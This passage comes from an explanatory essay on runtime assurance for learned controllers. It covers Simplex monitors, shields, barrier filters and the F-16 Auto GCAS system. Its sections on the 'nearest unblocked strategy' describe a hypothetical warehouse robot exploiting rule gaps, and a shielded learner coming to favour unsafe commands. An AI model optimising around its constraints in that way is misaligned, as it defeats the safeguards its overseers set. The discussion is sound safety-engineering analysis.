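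These results come from simulations in which one monitor commanded every aircraft and had an exact model of how each would respond. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for uncertain positions and disturbances only in the robot experiment, where computing all the possible outcomes took about two milliseconds. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, a single processor handling fifteen aircraft could forecast about seven seconds of flight in each two-second cycle, but a crossing takes nearly two minutes. A version for real aircraft would need faster code or more processors. Without them, the aircraft would fall back on their stored plans more often, which would be safe but delay their missions.

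### Retraining the network after a refusal

Black-Box Simplex overrules a controller's dangerous commands, however often the controller proposes them. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex architecture also uses these refusals to improve the controller. Its fallback is verified in the usual way, and its main controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to earn a higher numerical reward.

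While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, but they don't reach the motors. The system simulates each command for one step and scores the result. A command that the monitor would refuse receives a large penalty, and any other command receives the ordinary reward for the task. The network learns from these scores until it regains control. Phan and colleagues require more than the absence of immediate danger before the system returns control. In one version, the system simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if the monitor would pass all its commands.

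The design was tested on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and 32 distance sensors around its edge. The fallback brakes, turns the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on slowly enough to stop again. At top speed, the monitor requires 0.41 metres between the rover and the nearest obstacle: 0.2 for braking, 0.2 as a safety distance, and 0.01 for anything that protrudes between two sensors. Control returns to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres guarantees the network at least four steps before the monitor can refuse its commands again, which prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback.

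The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates while the fallback was driving. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any protection from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached the target from 865 of them and proposed a command that the monitor would have refused in 100. After retraining, it reached the target from 970 and proposed such a command in 8. Three million further updates of ordinary training produced much less improvement, with the network reaching the target from 879 and proposing such a command in 78. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining examples, which are concentrated in states near the boundary that the rover actually visits.

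The retrained rover still needs its monitor, because 8 dangerous runs in 1,000 is far too many for a machine working among people. The obstacles were also in the same places during testing as during training.

Their other main experiment involved an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't remove insulin, so the fallback switches the pump off. A state is recoverable if, with the pump off, the patient's blood sugar would never fall below 4 millimoles per litre.

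Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the network too little. In 250 of the first 400 runs the fallback had to take over, but in the remaining 9,600 it never did. Without protection, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting points in the test, and the retrained network from none. (The number of updates is unclear: the results list 61, which is hard to square with 250 runs that led to retraining.)

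Phan and colleagues give the safe range for blood sugar as 4 to 11 millimoles per litre, but the monitor enforces only the lower limit. The fallback is to switch off the pump, which does nothing to lower high blood sugar, so the monitor could hardly enforce the upper limit too. Only the reward discourages the network from letting blood sugar rise too far, so the patient has no guarantee against high blood sugar. The experiment also used a simple model of the patient between meals, with every relevant quantity known exactly.

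### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor chooses between two commands, so a vehicle can go from full acceleration to full braking in a single step. Filters based on control barrier functions can choose any command that the actuators allow. Hobbs and colleagues describe them as solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose u in U to minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

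The first part selects the command closest to the one the learned component proposed. In the second part, h is the function that defines the safe region, and ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h would change under the command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The inequality therefore allows h to fall quickly deep inside the region but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary h cannot fall at all, which is the condition for invariance in Nagumo's theorem.

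For the vehicle and the wall, h falls at the rate 2x₂(1 + u). If engineers choose α(h) = h, the inequality limits the acceleration of an approaching vehicle to

u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1

Suppose the learned component outputs full acceleration, u = 1, at 8 units from the wall. At speed 2, the barrier filter passes the command unchanged. At speed 3, it reduces the acceleration to about 0.17. At speed 3.5, it brakes at just under half strength, and at speed 4 it brakes fully. A Simplex monitor deciding every 0.1 units of time would pass full acceleration at any speed up to about 3.8 and command full braking above that speed. The barrier filter intervenes earlier but more gently, and a different α would change how early and how gently.

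The filter's guarantee requires that some available command always satisfies the inequality. In this example, full braking always does, because it stops h from falling. The command must also affect how fast h changes. If h were the distance to the wall, its rate of change would depend only on the vehicle's current speed, and the filter could not alter it by changing the command.

Of the methods in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial, only the optimisation-based filter requires no fallback when engineers know the safe region in advance. The tutorial still recommends one in case the optimisation finds no solution. Mehmood and colleagues criticise this kind of filter because it may become unsafe if its optimisation fails at a single step, whereas their own architecture still has its stored plan.

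"Closest" also needs a definition. If a command combines steering and braking, somebody has to decide how many degrees of steering angle count as much as one newton of braking force. The closest command also may not serve the same purpose as the original. For example, a slightly smaller swerve might not take a car around a pothole.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to make the intervention gradual. The system carries out a weighted average of the learned command and the fallback's command, giving the fallback more weight as the risk grows. This average is always within the actuators' limits if those limits are simple ranges, but it isn't always safe. If one command steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, their average steers into the pillar. The design therefore still allows for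 a hard switch when a check on the command itself fails.

### Removing actions from a list

A shield works on systems with a finite number of states and actions. Phan and colleagues describe the original version, by Alshiekh and colleagues, as software generated automatically from a model of the system and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

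Suppose a robot moves along a corridor divided into cells, at a speed between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves that many cells. The computer first marks the states in which the robot will hit the end wall whatever action it takes. These are speed 3 with fewer than two free cells ahead, and speed 2 with none. It then marks any state in which every action leads to either a collision or a marked state, which adds speed 3 with exactly two free cells. Another pass finds nothing new, so the unmarked states are the viability kernel.

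The shield is now a table that lists, for each unmarked state, the actions that lead to another unmarked state. At speed 2 with three free cells ahead, the robot may slow down or keep its speed. Accelerating would take it through all three cells and leave it at speed 3 against the wall, so the shield removes that action.

At runtime the shield only has to look up entries in the table. But a machine with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so engineers must first build a finite approximation, and the shield's reliability depends on how accurate that approximation is.

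### What each method requires

Every one of these methods requires the constraint set and a model of the machine. They differ in what else somebody has to supply.

| Method | Also required |
|---|---|
| Simplex with a region computed in advance | The safe region, a fallback with a proof that it keeps the machine there, and a rule for returning control |
| Simplex with simulation | A fallback, a backup set, a length for the simulation and a rule for returning control |
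| Black-Box Simplex | A permanently safe plan to start with, and a correct test for permanent safety |
| Neural Simplex | Everything that ordinary Simplex requires, plus a reward for retraining |
| Barrier-function filter | A function h whose region is control invariant, the function α, and a measure of how close two commands are |
| Shield | A finite list of states and actions, and the safety rules in a formal language |

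In Neural Simplex, only the reward describes the task. For the rover, Phan and colleagues set the penalty for a refused command at 20,000 points and the reward for reaching the target at 10,000. Different values might have made the rover drive more slowly or erratically, but they could not have made the protected rover hit an obstacle, provided that the model and the sensors were right, because the monitor never uses the reward.

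## How much specification the envelope saves

An envelope separates safety from the task, which makes it attractive to people who cannot specify good behaviour in full. Their argument has five premises:

1. People can write down what must never happen.
2. Engineers can compute a region from which the system can always avoid it.
3. The system can tell, while it runs, whether it is inside that region.
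4. An acceptable fallback exists.
5. Staying inside the region secures what matters most.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the system breaks none of the written rules, whatever the learned component does. This would be true even if nobody cared about the rules. Premise 5 connects the rules to what people want, so the claim that an envelope avoids the specification problem depends on that premise.

The version of premise 5 worth testing is the weaker one, that owners can notice and correct whatever goes wrong inside the region, such as a late parcel. The stronger version, that a system inside the region will do what its owners wanted, is false, because the robot that never leaves its charger stays inside the region without doing what they wanted.

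### What designers no longer have to write

The saving is largest at the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Researchers elsewhere submit control programs through a website, and a swarm of small wheeled robots runs them in a 12-by-14-foot arena. Checking every program beforehand would be too difficult for the staff, so a barrier-function filter prevents collisions while changing the robots' commands as little as it can. The staff need a rule that protects their equipment, but they don't have to specify what a good experiment looks like.

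Premise 5 is easy to accept there because the people who run the laboratory and the people who visit it want different things. Those who run it want the robots undamaged, and it matters very little to them if a program drives the robots in pointless circles. More often, the same people want both safety and a finished task.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this kind, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the designers don't know how. They know that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They also know that the outflow is at most 1 litre per second and that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres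 per second when the valve is open.

A computer uses these facts to generate a shield that forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. Nobody had to write down the 93-litre limit or work out how energy use depends on the water level. The learner found a good policy for energy use by trial and error.

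Alshiekh and colleagues trained two different learning algorithms on the tank, and the argument for the shield's correctness doesn't depend on either. Owners can therefore retrain a component without redoing the safety proof. They still need to retest the system's performance, because the monitor may refuse more of the retrained component's commands, which would leave the fallback in control for more of the time.

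The third saving is in certification. According to Hobbs and colleagues, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers. They describe runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification, because the main controller no longer has to meet safety standards that may not suit it. ASTM International published a standard practice for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2017. It first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft systems. A manufacturer that follows the practice still has to convince a regulator that its monitor, fallback and safe region are sound.

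### When the method is not worth using

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance can make a system more expensive and more complex, add parts that can fail, give attackers more targets, and even increase the evidence that certification requires. They advise against using it if a simple controller could meet the requirements or if exhaustive checking of the main controller is feasible. It may also be a needless complication if the system is not critical to safety or to a mission.

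The first question leaves a fairly narrow range of suitable problems. The fallback must be simple enough to verify and good enough to keep the machine safe, but not good enough to do the whole job.

The tutorial also does not suggest that specification work disappears. It quotes a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

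### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

A monitor cannot enforce some requirements, however carefully people write them. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only security policies that are safety properties.

The monitor must halt every run that violates the requirement and leave every other run alone. It can't do this for a liveness property, such as "every parcel eventually reaches the dock". At any point in a run, a missing parcel could still arrive later, so the monitor never halts the program and permits even a run in which a parcel stays on the shelf forever. Halting that run wouldn't help, since the parcel would then never arrive. With a safety property, the monitor can halt the program just before the step that would violate the property.

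Basin (2012), in a later refinement of this work, points out that the monitor must also be able to determine compliance from the program's own sequence of actions. This rules out requirements that compare several runs. For example, a monitor watching one delivery cannot detect whether the robot serves one department faster than another.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Basin distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. "The parcel arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing before the parcel arrives. The same problem is more dangerous in machines that move, because a vehicle heading for a wall keeps moving after the monitor halts its program. A monitor for a physical machine therefore has to enforce a safe region and not just the rule itself.

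An edit automaton, described in *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), is a monitor that can suppress a program's actions or insert its own, as well as halt the program. This lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Suppose a stock-control program must eventually record a customer for every parcel it removes from the inventory. The monitor can hold back the removal until the program produces the record, and then carry out both. If the record never comes, the parcel stays in the inventory, so the requirement is still met.

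Holding an action back works for database entries but not for motor commands to an inverted pendulum, because the pendulum falls while the monitor waits. A physical system can still insert actions, as edit automata do. A Simplex monitor already suppresses one command and inserts another from the fallback. If the fallback's commands could also finish the task, the monitor could enforce progress as well as safety.

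### Deadlines in place of "eventually"

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues did this for tasks with deadlines in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (2023). They knew of no earlier Simplex design that enforced anything beyond safety invariants, which require the state to always stay within some set. Their design also enforces bounded liveness, which requires that whenever one condition arises, another follows within a fixed time. Despite its name, bounded liveness is a safety property because it sets a deadline, so the design is consistent with Schneider's result.

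The example system has two water tanks joined by a pipe. A controller feeds water into the left tank, and the right tank drains constantly. Neither tank may fill above 0.8 metres, and whenever the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must reach at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units.

The water levels alone don't show whether the system can still meet the deadline, so the design adds a clock to the state. The clock starts when the right tank falls below 0.12 metres. A low tank may be recoverable with plenty of time left, but not with only one unit of time left. The deadline then becomes one more boundary of a safe region, and the monitor can check it as usual.

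Maderbacher and colleagues ran this system with several unverified controllers, including one that never let any water in. On its own, that controller would empty the right tank. Under the Simplex architecture, the tank has to be refilled on time, and only the fallback will refill it.

Progress is therefore guaranteed only as far as the fallback can do the work. To guarantee that a warehouse robot delivers each parcel within ten minutes, engineers would need a verified fallback that can do the same. They might then ask, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend, whether they need the learned component at all. They could still need it if it usually delivers in two minutes. But they would first have had to specify and verify an adequate delivery, which the envelope was meant to avoid.

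*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) later reduced this burden a little. When the fallback cannot be shown to handle a state, software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to a state the fallback can be shown to handle. This extends the fallback automatically, but the designer still supplies the original.

### Safe driving and failed missions

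In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) used a simulator of motorway driving to test what happens when designers leave the task out of the envelope. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted zones or exhausting a fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri then corrupted the commands from the car's planner with faults that need not cause a crash. Some made the car skip a checkpoint, some sent it towards a restricted zone, and some delayed it until it could no longer finish within its budget.

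They ran each kind of monitor 108 times. The table shows four of the six arrangements they compared.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Rate of detecting mission problems | Rate of restricted-zone violations | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
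| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor reacted to dangerous driving, but no more missions were completed with it than without a monitor. This was almost inevitable because nobody had given it the checkpoints, the zones or the budget. A restricted zone is as easy to write into a constraint set as a wall, and a requirement to finish within a budget is a kind of deadline. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm of omitting requirements than of any limit on what runtime assurance can enforce.

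The monitor in the third row of the table had the mission rules but applied them only to the present state, and it intervened about 30 times per run without completing more missions. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often acted after the mission had deteriorated badly. A mission can become impossible before it breaks any rule, just as a car can be certain to hit a wall before touching it. The monitor that looked ahead did much better with far fewer interventions.

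Even so, about a quarter of its missions failed. Its fallback keeps to the lane and slows down, which protects the car but does not get it to a checkpoint it is about to miss. The designers also had to describe the mission and model the car's progress through it, so the improvement from 44 to 73 percent came from adding specification back.

Whether this counts against premise 5 depends on the vehicle. If a delivery van arrives safely at the wrong depot, the company loses an afternoon's work. If an ambulance arrives safely at the wrong place, a patient may die even though the ambulance broke no rule about how it drives. Completing the mission is part of what matters most for an ambulance, and an envelope that covers only the driving doesn't ensure it.

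### The reward inside the shield

Designers still have to specify what the learned component should do within the permitted region. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise round a block. The shield stopped it from hitting the walls but had no information about direction. The car learned to go clockwise only because it was rewarded for each step that way and penalised for each step the other way. If someone had swapped the reward and penalty by mistake, the shielded car would have learned to drive the wrong way round the block without crashing.

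The mathematics makes the same point. A reinforcement learner looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward in total:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] over all policies π in Π

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A shield that removes actions reduces Π to a smaller set of policies, Π_safe. The rewards stay the same. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges with a shield, provided that it has access to the shield's state. It converges on the best policy in Π_safe as the reward measures it, so any mistake in the reward is still there.

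A shield makes the reward easier to write. Without one, designers have to penalise unsafe behaviour in the reward, and Hobbs and colleagues note that these penalties are hard to weight correctly and don't guarantee safety in operation. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit coloured squares in a fixed order on a grid with walls and bombs. A shielded robot reached the highest reward, but an unshielded one with large penalties for unsafe actions never did. In their driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

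These were small problems with accurate models. A computer generated the grid shield in two seconds from an exact description of the grid world. In a more complex video game, where a submarine collects divers, a shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing but made no difference to the score.

### Taking the shield away

Whether a network inside a shield has learned to be safe depends on how it was rewarded when the shield intervened, so a year of good behaviour inside the shield is not enough to show that it has.

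Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score a learner's unsafe choice when the shield carries out a safe action instead. The first penalises the choice, so that the learner tends to avoid it in future. The second gives it the reward that the safe action earned. With the second method, steering at a wall can become part of the learner's best policy, because in its experience doing so always results in a harmless turn. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases, since even penalties do not guarantee that the learner stops making unsafe choices.

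The penalties can also make the learner worse at its task. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, only one robot found the best route. It ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The robot received no penalty for the others, so it had no incentive to become safe on its own.

When a shield removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, the learner never tries them and so gains no experience of how bad they are. If someone then removes the shield, the learner's estimates of those actions' value may be little better than guesses.

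Retraining with penalties made Phan and colleagues' rover much safer when it ran without its monitor. But the safety guarantee still applies only to the network and monitor together, so it is lost if someone copies the network into a machine without the monitor.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

If the reward is wrong, a learner with a shield will still try to maximise it within the shield's limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, called this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid the option that a strong optimiser ranks highest, it moves to the best option they have not forbidden, which is often very similar and harmful for the same reason.

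The warehouse robot saves time by dropping parcels onto the dock, and the higher it lets go, the more time it saves. After seeing broken glassware, the designers forbid the robot to release a parcel more than 30 centimetres above the dock. The robot now releases every parcel at exactly 30 centimetres, so the rule achieves very little if glassware breaks when dropped from 20. If the designers lower the limit for parcels marked as glass, the robot might tip them off its tray instead, since the rule covers only parcels released from the gripper.

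When the reward rises steadily towards a forbidden area, the best permitted option lies right at the edge of that area. This is harmless if the edge is in the right place. The vehicle that accelerates towards a wall until the last safe moment is on the edge of its viability kernel, and it still stops in time. It is dangerous if people put the edge in the wrong place, or if unmeasured harms extend past the edge into the permitted area. A good optimiser will go to these dangerous places whenever the reward is highest there, while a mediocre controller might rarely reach them.

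One of the main attractions of runtime assurance is that proving the system obeys its rules gets no harder as the learned component becomes more capable. But the proof covers only the written rules, and a more capable component is better at finding actions that those rules allow but that go against people's interests. A set of rules that worked well with last year's network may therefore fail with this year's, even if the monitor, the fallback and the proof are unchanged.

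Yudkowsky's point rests on argument rather than measurement, and it is stronger for machines that can do more. It applies only when the rules allow a harmful action that the reward favours. The hot-water tank's controller can only open or close a valve, and it is hard to think of a harmful way to do so that the rules on level and wear would miss. A robot with an arm and a gripper that can move freely around a warehouse has many more possible actions.

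### Listing what is permitted

One reply is to list what the system may do and forbid everything else. Unforeseen tricks, which a list of prohibitions would miss, are then forbidden by default. For example, instead of limiting the height from which the robot may drop a parcel, the designers could allow it to open its gripper only when the parcel is resting on a surface. That rule excludes drops from every height.

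A safe region already works partly in this way. The monitor refuses any command, including one for an unfamiliar manoeuvre, unless it can show that the result is inside the region. But this applies only to quantities in the state. If the state consists of position, heading and speed, the region places no limit on how the robot handles glass, how much noise it makes or whether it blocks a fire exit for an hour.

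The designers can add more quantities to the state and more conditions to the list, but each addition has a drawback. For example, the gripper rule stops the robot from tossing cushions into a bin, even though tossing them is quick and does no damage. To allow it, someone has to write an exception for soft parcels and decide what counts as soft. As exceptions accumulate, the list turns into a description of good parcel handling, which the designers had hoped to avoid writing.

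They could instead keep the list short and accept the loss of useful behaviour. Suppose the robot may only repeat forty complete routes, including every movement of its arm, that staff have watched and approved. It would be very unlikely to break glass in a new way, but it couldn't use a newly opened aisle, and further training could improve only its choice among the forty routes.

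## What one working envelope had to specify

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over the Arizona desert during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, while his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed without his input.

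The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. Its unverified component is a human pilot, much as the unverified component in Sha's example was a patient with a morphine pump. Auto GCAS is a favourable test of the premise that people can write down what must never happen, because nobody disputes that hitting the ground is a disaster, and maps show where the ground is.

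Auto GCAS has one fallback, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. While the pilot flies, a computer keeps projecting the path this manoeuvre would follow if it started now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the manoeuvre starts, and it ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. This check defines the safe region implicitly, so nobody had to compute the region for every ridge and valley. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and warns the pilot before taking control.

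The computer doesn't have to work out whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's first save was during a steep strafing attack, a deliberate dive to fire at something on the ground.

### Three requirements out of twenty

The system's requirements went beyond "never hit the ground". Hobbs and colleagues list twenty of them in general terms. Only three come under "prevent collisions", and these cover when the recovery starts, when it ends and what manoeuvre it consists of. Eleven come under "do no harm" and six under "do not interfere", and the designers ranked both headings above preventing collisions.

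Hobbs and colleagues say that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance, and rough arithmetic also supports it. Auto GCAS has saved about one aircraft a year. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had it. If each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would fly about 120,000 hours annually, nearly all of them with the pilot in proper control. Even a fault that made the system wreck just one sound aircraft in that many hours would destroy about as many aircraft as the system saves.

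Several of the requirements forbid an automatic recovery in situations where pulling up could be dangerous or pointless.

| Situation | Problem with an automatic pull-up |
|---|---|
| Refuelling in the air | The aircraft could hit the tanker |
| Landing | Every landing is a descent to the ground |
| Speed too low | The wings cannot produce enough lift for the manoeuvre |
| Wings already at a very steep angle to the airflow | Pulling harder could make the aircraft uncontrollable |
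| Failure of a subsystem that Auto GCAS relies on | The aircraft could manoeuvre on false data |

Hobbs and colleagues give an example of the last problem. If the navigation system fails, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore has separate hardware and software tests to reduce the risk that a single failure causes such a manoeuvre.

Every exception also leaves a gap in the protection. A pilot who becomes disoriented while landing at night may fly into the ground without automatic recovery, because the designers decided that interrupting ordinary landings would be worse. Someone also had to decide how the computer would recognise a landing, since the rule "never hit the ground" doesn't define one.

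### Diving at the ground to find a number

The requirement "do not interfere" was too vague to program. Pilots must be able to fly low and attack targets on the ground, and a recovery that came too early would disrupt both. The designers therefore defined a nuisance-free recovery as one that began after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and they had to ask pilots when that would be.

In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated the timing, precision and aggressiveness of the recovery, and their anxiety during it.

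The researchers expressed the timing of a recovery as "time available", which is zero if the recovery just scrapes the ground and greater if it starts earlier. Based on the pilots' results, they counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available.

A simplified calculation turns this into feet. Suppose an aircraft dives at a constant speed v and an angle γ below the horizontal, with its wings level, and the pull-up reaches its full strength of n times gravity at once. Before it levels out, the aircraft loses a height of

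(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for a 5 g pull-up at 400 knots, to the nearest 50 feet.

| Dive angle | Lowest height at which a pull-up avoids the ground | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 450 ft | 950 ft |
| 45° | 1,000 ft | 1,700 ft |
| 60° | 1,650 ft | 2,550 ft |

A recovery has to start above the first height, or the aircraft crashes, and below the second, or it counts as a nuisance. The real heights are greater because the aircraft may first have to roll upright and needs time to reach 5 g.

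Any allowance for error has to fit into the same 1.5 seconds. In the 30-degree dive, about 500 feet has to cover errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted pull-up. With a coarser map, the designers would need a larger buffer and recoveries would start sooner, which may be why the requirement for accurate terrain data comes under "do not interfere".

The lower limit comes from physics, but the upper limit depends on how close to the ground these pilots were willing to fly. Another group might have given a different number.

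### Why a false alarm is a safety problem

In a psychological study of Auto GCAS's development and introduction, one pilot said that a single false fly-up (an automatic recovery when no collision is imminent) would probably make pilots switch the system off. One pilot's remark is weak evidence, but the designers had good reason to worry about it because they had given pilots an off switch.

The designers included the switch partly to win pilots' trust, and Hobbs and colleagues report that it did. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose between two levels of protection. The "norm" setting has buffers that suit most flying. The "min" setting shrinks them so that pilots can fly very low without nuisance recoveries, but it gives less protection. The designers thus left pilots part of the judgement about how much risk is acceptable on each flight.

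In the theory, enforcing a region smaller than the viability kernel rules out some useful behaviour but never reduces safety. In practice, it can reduce safety if someone can turn the monitor off. Suppose larger buffers would let Auto GCAS prevent 99 percent of impending crashes instead of 95 percent when switched on, but the extra false alarms would lead a fifth of pilots to switch it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, the system would prevent only about 79 percent of crashes overall.

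People accept more false alarms when an interruption does less harm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, but it can reopen its doors unnecessarily quite often because passengers can usually take the stairs. False alarms are less acceptable in Auto GCAS, where a needless pull-up can ruin a military mission.

The off switch also makes the F-16 an imperfect model for a machine run by a neural network. The Simplex guarantee holds whatever the unverified component does, but Auto GCAS protects only pilots who leave it on and let it finish the recovery. The designers of a warehouse robot would prevent the network from operating such a switch. The warehouse manager would probably still have one, and might well turn the monitor off if it stopped the robot every few minutes.

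### When two monitors disagree

The F-16's single fallback is easy to test beforehand, and it resembles what pilots already learn to do. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity contributed to pilots' good opinion of the system. For less capable aircraft, some experimental designs consider three or more manoeuvres. One popular approach is to wait until only one would still work, then carry it out, which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible.

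A related system, Auto ACAS, prevents collisions between aircraft and evaluates nine manoeuvres. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes Auto ICAS, which combines Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS in one system.

Running the two monitors side by side would not be enough. Suppose an F-16 is diving towards a ridge while another aircraft crosses just above its recovery path. The ground monitor commands the F-16 to pull up, and the air monitor commands it to stay low. Each command avoids one hazard, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both.

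Engineers can always merge two safe regions into a larger one, but the overlap of two safe regions need not be safe. From a state in the overlap, the command that keeps the aircraft in the first region may differ from the one that keeps it in the second, so engineers have to compute a new region from both rules together. This region is often smaller than the overlap, so the monitor has to intervene sooner, before the aircraft reaches a state where the two rules conflict.

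If another aircraft appears too late for that, the designers need a ranking of the two dangers. Hitting the ridge might be certain and kill one pilot, while a midair collision might be only likely but kill two. The designers cannot derive from the equations of flight which monitor should take priority. The ban on automatic recoveries during refuelling is already a crude ranking, since it disables ground-collision protection whenever the aircraft is taking fuel from a tanker.

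### Counting saves and failures

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The number of lives saved has already passed an earlier Air Force forecast, reported by Airman Magazine, that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the F-16 fleet's remaining service.

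A "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. The instructor in 2016 could not tell at first whether his student had woken up or the system had taken over, and only the cockpit recording showed which. Pilots sometimes wake in time without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, but he regained consciousness after repeated radio calls from another pilot and flew home.

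Some pilots who black out wake too late to avoid a crash. Air Combat Command's *180404 ACC Creech F16 Thunderbird AIB Narrative Report* describes a pilot who blacked out in a dive in 2018 and began to move the controls about one second before the fatal impact. Most of the recorded saves probably did save the pilot, since a pilot who is still unconscious when the automatic recovery starts has very little time left to wake and pull up.

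A crash counts as a failure of the monitor only if the aircraft had Auto GCAS, the system was switched on and no exception applied. The Taiwanese F-16 that crashed into the sea in January 2026 does not count, because it had not yet received the system. A former F-16 instructor also warned against blaming that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

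The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. But that figure describes what the system can do when it is available, and its record in service also depends on the exceptions and on whether pilots leave it on. Test flights, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate is very likely below about 1 in 560. The tests are good evidence that the fallback works, but they don't show how often the system would annoy pilots on ordinary missions.

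### Thirty years of revision

Engineers developed the technology in the 1980s, and Airman Magazine describes it as fully functional by the early 1990s. The programme then stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis used accident counts without adjusting for hours flown. When he made that adjustment, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

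So people needed good statistics to decide that even a harm this obvious deserved an envelope. People may have died because of the delay. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died when their F-16 flew into the ground. A later commander of the pilot's squadron, quoted by Air Force Reserve Command, said that Auto GCAS could have saved them.

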